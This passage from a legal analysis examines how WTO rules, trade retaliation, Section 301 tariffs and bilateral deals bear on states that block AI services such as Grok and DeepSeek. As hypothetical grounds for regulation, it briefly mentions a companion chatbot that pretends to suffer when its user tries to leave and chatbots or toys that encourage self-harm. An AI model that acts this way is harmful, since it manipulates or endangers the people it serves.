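Neither definition covers a block meant to prevent the first such incident, because the state must act "in time of" the emergency. A government that fears harm from future models would do better to plead public order, which requires a serious threat but no international crisis.

### AI inside goods

If a state bans a talking toy because of its built-in model, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) may apply alongside GATT. The agreement covers technical regulations, which are mandatory rules about a product's characteristics or related production methods. These rules can prohibit a characteristic as well as require one. In the asbestos dispute, the Appellate Body held that France had regulated products' characteristics by requiring them to contain no asbestos. In the seal dispute, it rejected the panel's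 finding that the European rules were a technical regulation, because access to the market depended mainly on who had hunted the seals and why.

A rule that toys must not explain suicide methods to children would therefore probably be a technical regulation. A rule against toys from developers that ignore safety warnings concerns the company's conduct, so it probably would not be a technical regulation, and the state would have to defend it under GATT.

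Technical regulations must not discriminate against imports or be "more trade-restrictive than necessary" to achieve a legitimate aim. Panels consider the risks of not achieving that aim. The agreement names health, safety, national security and the prevention of deception as legitimate aims, but the list is open, so a state can also rely on public morals. The main advantage for the state is that the complaining government must prove that the toy rule is too restrictive.

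States must notify the WTO of many draft technical regulations and let other governments comment. In an emergency, a state can ban a dangerous toy first and notify the WTO afterwards. The European Union notified the WTO of its draft AI Act in 2021. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) reports that other governments have notified AI measures too, and that the WTO's Committee on Technical Barriers to Trade has discussed concerns about digital rules. These discussions let a developer's home government object to a rule without starting a dispute.

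As da Fonseca Azevedo notes, it is still unclear how well AI fits the agreement, partly because the technology can adapt. A toy may pass inspection at the border, then behave differently after a model update. International standards could help, since the agreement generally expects states to base their rules on them. The main international AI standards committee had published 31 by August 2024 and was developing another 36. If a relevant standard covered how toys talk to children, a state that followed it would have a much safer defence than one that wrote its own test.

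### Choosing a ground

| Ground | Test | Burden of proof | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public morals, GATS XIV(a) | Real moral standard, necessity, even application | Blocking state, but the complainant must name any alternative | App that makes sexual deepfakes |
| Life and health, GATS XIV(b) | Real health risk, necessity, even application | Same as public morals | Chatbot that encourages self-harm |
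| Domestic law, GATS XIV(c) | Lawful rule, block that enforces it, necessity, even application | Same as public morals | Chatbot that breaks privacy law |
| Security, GATS XIV bis | Emergency, genuine security interest, plausible link | Blocking state, which judges necessity itself | Model used in another state's cyberattack |
| TBT Agreement, goods only | No discrimination, no more restriction than necessary | Complaining government | Toy that gives children dangerous advice |

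The public morals defence is most useful when people consider a practice wrong but the state cannot easily measure the harm. For example, a society can object to a companion chatbot that pretends to suffer whenever its user tries to leave, even if the chatbot causes no illness and breaks no existing law. The defence can also justify a new law that itself breaches GATS, and a state can use it to object to forced labour in a model's development abroad. It does not require an international emergency.

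The public morals defence is weaker than other grounds when the state has good evidence of physical harm. A panel that sees medical records and chat logs from a self-harm case does not need to decide what a society believes about machines. The defence is also weaker when a developer has broken a clear privacy rule, or when officials gave only security reasons for the block at the time, because a moral reason is hard to add later, as the American tax credit dispute shows.

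A government can plead public morals alongside another ground, but each plea needs its own evidence. If Italy claimed that its order against DeepSeek also protected public morals, it would have to connect the order to a moral standard, but the regulator's findings were all about data protection.

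## What a ruling is worth in practice

A government that loses a WTO dispute over an AI block has a duty to change its rules, but no one can force it to. The winner can only respond by withdrawing trade benefits it gives the loser. That takes years, and since December 2019 many losing governments have been able to stop a ruling from taking effect.

### From ruling to retaliation

Once the Dispute Settlement Body adopts a report, the losing state must bring its measure into line with WTO rules. If it cannot do so at once, it gets a "reasonable period of time", and an arbitrator sets the length if the two governments disagree on it. The usual maximum is 15 months. In the betting dispute, the WTO adopted the rulings on 20 April 2005, and an arbitrator gave the United States until early April 2006.

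A losing state that misses its deadline can offer compensation, usually by opening another part of its market, but the winner must agree. Otherwise the winner can ask for permission to retaliate by suspending some of its own obligations towards the loser. The retaliation may not exceed the value of the trade the winner is losing. It should target the same sector if possible, then other services, and goods or intellectual property only if retaliating in services would be impracticable or ineffective. If the loser objects to the amount or the target, arbitrators decide.

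These remedies do not cover past losses. In practice, the arbitrators count only trade lost after the deadline for compliance. If a country unlawfully blocks a chatbot for two years and lifts the block before the deadline, the developer gets nothing.

Temporary blocks therefore carry almost no legal risk. The complaining government must normally allow 60 days for talks before requesting a panel, and the longest of the Grok blocks of January 2026 ended after 22 days. This may help explain why no WTO member appears to have formally challenged a block on an AI service. The new disputes before the Dispute Settlement Body on 24 November 2026 concerned American tariffs and Turkish rules on electric vehicles, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

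### Antigua's award

When its deadline expired, the United States said that it had already complied, although it had not changed any law. It relied on a statement by its Justice Department that existing law prohibited remote betting on horse races across state lines. *The WTO Gambling Dispute*, a note from the American Society of International Law, records that a panel rejected this view in March 2007. In June, Antigua asked for permission to retaliate.

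Antigua claimed losses of $3.4 billion a year. The United States told the WTO arbitrators that this was nearly four times Antigua's gross domestic product and that the true figure was no more than $0.5 million. In December 2007, the arbitrators put the losses at $21 million a year. IELP Blog's *The Gambling Arbitration* (2007) said the United States must be "pretty happy with that amount".

The result depended on how the arbitrators thought the United States would have complied with the ruling. Antigua assumed that the United States would have opened its whole remote betting market. A majority of the WTO arbitrators thought it more reasonable to assume that it would have opened only remote betting on horse races, where it had failed to show equal treatment. One arbitrator disagreed, but the majority's approach removed most of Antigua's claim because horse racing was a small part of the betting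 market.

A foreign AI developer could be disappointed in the same way. If a government loses because it left a faulty domestic chatbot online, it can comply by blocking that chatbot too, and the foreign developer would still have no access to the market.

The arbitrators accepted that Antigua could not retaliate effectively in services. Antigua imports much of what it needs, so cutting off American suppliers would mostly have hurt its own people. The arbitrators therefore allowed it to suspend protection for American intellectual property, such as copyright. Antigua received formal permission on 28 January 2013 (Intellectual Property Watch, *Antigua To Retaliate Against US By Suspending IP Rights Protection*, 2013), almost ten years after it first asked for talks.

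Antigua does not appear to have used that permission. In June 2014, it criticised the United States at the WTO but made no direct threat, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Bark But No Bite* (2014). Infojustice reports that Antigua later announced it would suspend American copyrights by the end of the year if the United States did not comply. In September 2017, Antigua was still complaining that the United States was misrepresenting the dispute, according to *US Misrepresentations Called Out By Antigua In Online Gambling Case At WTO* (New, 2017). An undated American government page, USTR's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, lists the case as pending.

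The award caps the benefits that Antigua may withhold from the United States at $21 million a year. The annual caps add up to about $290 million from January 2013 to December 2026, but the United States does not owe Antigua this money.

Wohl suggests in *The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute* that threatening to suspend intellectual property rights may give small countries more leverage, but that carrying out the threat may be difficult and costly. Antigua would have to put a value on every copied film or program to stay within the limit on its retaliation. It could not easily export the copies either, since other countries would still protect the rights.

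Meanwhile, the United States tried to withdraw its promise on betting. It negotiated compensation with other WTO members, offering the European Union, for example, new commitments on services such as warehousing and technical testing. USTR predicted in its *Statement on Internet Gambling* that the dispute with Antigua would become "moot" once the change was complete. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *WTO Dispute Settlement*, the compensation agreements were not to take effect until the United States had settled with Antigua. The dispute therefore held up the withdrawal, even though Antigua could not make the United States open its market.

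### Small markets and large AI exporters

The betting dispute suggests that a large country can ignore a small one, but a small country that blocked a large country's AI model would be more exposed to retaliation. Suppose Courier's developer earned $50 a year from each of its 400,000 users in Arland. If Arland lost the dispute and kept the block, Belmark could retaliate by up to $20 million a year, close to Antigua's award. If Belmark were a large economy, it could put a tariff on Arland's fruit or clothing with little effect at home, while Arland's exporters might lose their main customer.

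The limit also protects Arland, because WTO rules do not let Belmark impose $2 billion of retaliation for $20 million of lost trade. A small country with few users therefore risks less by losing at the WTO than it might in a dispute outside it.

If Arland were instead a small country whose one successful AI company had lost access to a huge market, it would be much like Antigua. Its best chance would be to find other governments whose developers had also lost access, because several complainants can retaliate on a larger scale than one small country can.

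### Appeals without an appeal court

Retaliation is possible only if the ruling takes effect, and the losing state can often prevent this by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members because the United States blocks new appointments. In November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members, for the 102nd time, that the WTO start filling the vacancies. The United States refused again. It argued that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that the members never agreed to, and said it had identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

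A government can still appeal. The Dispute Settlement Body may not adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, and with nobody to hear the appeal, it stays pending indefinitely. Diplomats call this an appeal "into the void". The United States filed one against the ruling on its clean energy tax credits, as Indonesia had in 2022 after losing to the European Union over its export ban on nickel ore.

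A report without legal force can still help the winner. Since 2021, EU law has allowed the European Union to retaliate against a state that appeals a report to the defunct Appellate Body. Governments can also bargain over a report before anyone appeals. China and Türkiye, for example, received a panel report on Turkish electric vehicle rules in July 2026 and asked the Dispute Settlement Body to postpone considering it until 17 December while they negotiate.

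Some members have created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). They agree in advance to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators, whose award is binding and can lead to retaliation. Pauwelyn's *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)* (2023), written after the first appeal award, describes the procedure. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) listed 34 participants in March 2026, including China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Malaysia and the Philippines. The United States, India, Indonesia and South Korea were not among them.

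| Dispute over an AI block | Members of the MPIA | Could the winner get a binding ruling? |
|---|---|---|
| China against the European Union, over Italy's DeepSeek order | Both | Yes, even if the loser appeals |
| China against the United States, if it banned DeepSeek for the public | China only | Only if neither side appeals |
| United States against Indonesia, over a block like the one on Grok | Neither | Only if neither side appeals |

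In each of the second and third disputes, the governments could agree to use arbitrators for that dispute alone. They would be most likely to agree before the panel rules, while each still thinks it might win.

A permanent solution is not close. The WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 ended without an overall declaration, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) says that a day of talks there on WTO reform produced "no meaningful outcome". The chair's summary, quoted by the Third World Network, left dispute settlement for later, "when conditions are ripe and all are ready to engage". At an information session in October, members did discuss making panel reports final, which would end appeals into the void. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect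 the Appellate Body to remain inoperative "for years to come".

### Tariffs without a tribunal

The United States has a faster way to respond to a block on an American AI service. Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974 lets the government investigate foreign practices that it considers unreasonable and that burden American commerce, and then impose tariffs. The government makes the finding itself, and no arbitrator limits the tariffs to what the American company lost. Section 301 has become more important since February 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled against many tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law.

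Brazil is the closest example. Its courts blocked the social network X from August to October 2024 (CM Trade Law, *USTR Finds Certain Brazilian Practices in Six Issue Areas Actionable*, 2026). In June 2026, USTR (2026) found several Brazilian practices unreasonable, among them court orders against American platforms and, in at least one case, "shutting down a site altogether". A 25% tariff on many Brazilian goods took effect on 22 July, with exemptions for products such as coffee and beef (Price, *US imposing a 25% tariff on some Brazilian imports starting July 22*, 2026). The finding also covered ethanol, deforestation and other matters, so the block on X was only one of the reasons for the tariff. But the block had ended about 20 months before the finding, so lifting a block quickly does not protect a state from Section 301 as it does at the WTO.

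Brazil asked for a WTO panel on the tariffs in November 2026. The United States objected, which it can do only once, so Brazil can get its panel by asking again. But if the panel rules against the United States, the United States can block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal.

The European Union faced a similar threat in July, after it fined Google €890 million under its rules for large digital platforms. President Trump announced a Section 301 investigation the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). Yan Guangpu, a trade specialist interviewed in 冯's *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税* (2026), expects such tariffs to fall mostly on European exporters with little connection to technology. A regulator considering an AI block may therefore hear objections from its own country's farmers and carmakers.

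On 25 November 2026, after an investigation into manufacturing capacity, the United States proposed tariffs of up to 18% on goods from Malaysia and Indonesia, two of the countries that blocked Grok. Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026) reports that none of these tariffs is in effect and that requests to speak at the hearings are due by 5 January 2027. A government trying to lower such a tariff might hesitate to block an American chatbot, even though the proposal has nothing to do with AI.

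### The American deals with Malaysia and Indonesia

The United States has also negotiated digital rules directly with both countries. In October 2025, it signed the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (American Presidency Project, 2025). Article 3.2 requires Malaysia to refrain from measures that discriminate against American digital services. A footnote adds that Malaysia "has the right to regulate in the public interest".

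A block like the one on Grok would probably comply with the agreement if Malaysia treated all image generators with the same fault equally. But the agreement provides no tribunal to decide whether a block complies. If the United States thinks Malaysia has broken a promise, Article 7.4 lets it act under its domestic law, after seeking talks "when practicable".

Article 5.1 could even require Malaysia to block a foreign AI service. If the United States restricts imports of another country's goods or services for economic or national security reasons and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia must adopt a measure with "equivalent restrictive effect" or agree a timetable for one. Suppose the United States banned Chinese chatbots and Malaysia followed. China could not count on a binding ruling against the United States, but it could get one against Malaysia, because China and Malaysia both belong to the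 MPIA. Malaysia would have trouble relying on the public morals defence if its real reason for the ban was a promise to the United States, just as the Mercosur ruling did not help Brazil in the tyre dispute.

The agreement takes effect 60 days after both governments confirm they have completed their legal procedures. In July 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government would consult members of parliament before deciding whether to ratify it (The Star, *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, 2026). By December, Malaysia was asking the United States to take its commitments under the agreement into account when setting the new tariffs (Free Malaysia Today, *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari*, 2026).

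Indonesia promised in a July 2025 framework to give companies certainty about moving personal data to the United States and to remove tariff lines for digital products. According to *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions* (2026), a comparison by the technology industry group CCIA, the full agreement has a 90-day waiting period after the two governments exchange notices. It is unclear whether they have done so.

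### Changing the promise first

A government that expects to block AI services for years can change its schedule of commitments under Article XXI of GATS before it acts. The compensation it negotiates with affected members normally consists of new commitments in other sectors. These must be open to all WTO members, so the government cannot offer them to one large exporter alone.

If the talks fail, an affected member can take the matter to arbitration. Before changing its schedule, the government must then provide any compensation the arbitrators find is due. If it makes the change without doing so, the members that took part in the arbitration may withdraw equivalent benefits. If nobody asks for arbitration, the government is free to make the change.

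A government would probably owe less compensation for rewriting a trade commitment than for withdrawing it. It could keep data processing open but add a condition that AI agents must pass a published safety test. Developers with safe models would lose little, so their governments could claim less. The government imposing the test would also no longer need to argue about whether blocking a model that failed it was a zero quota. It would still have to treat all foreign countries alike.

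The procedure is too slow for an emergency, and it changes only a state's WTO commitments. Malaysia, for example, has opened more services under the CPTPP than at the WTO. Article 2.7 of its agreement with the United States would give the United States the services commitments Malaysia has made in trade agreements outside the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). If that agreement takes effect, Malaysia could rewrite its GATS schedule and still owe American AI companies the access it promised under the CPTPP.
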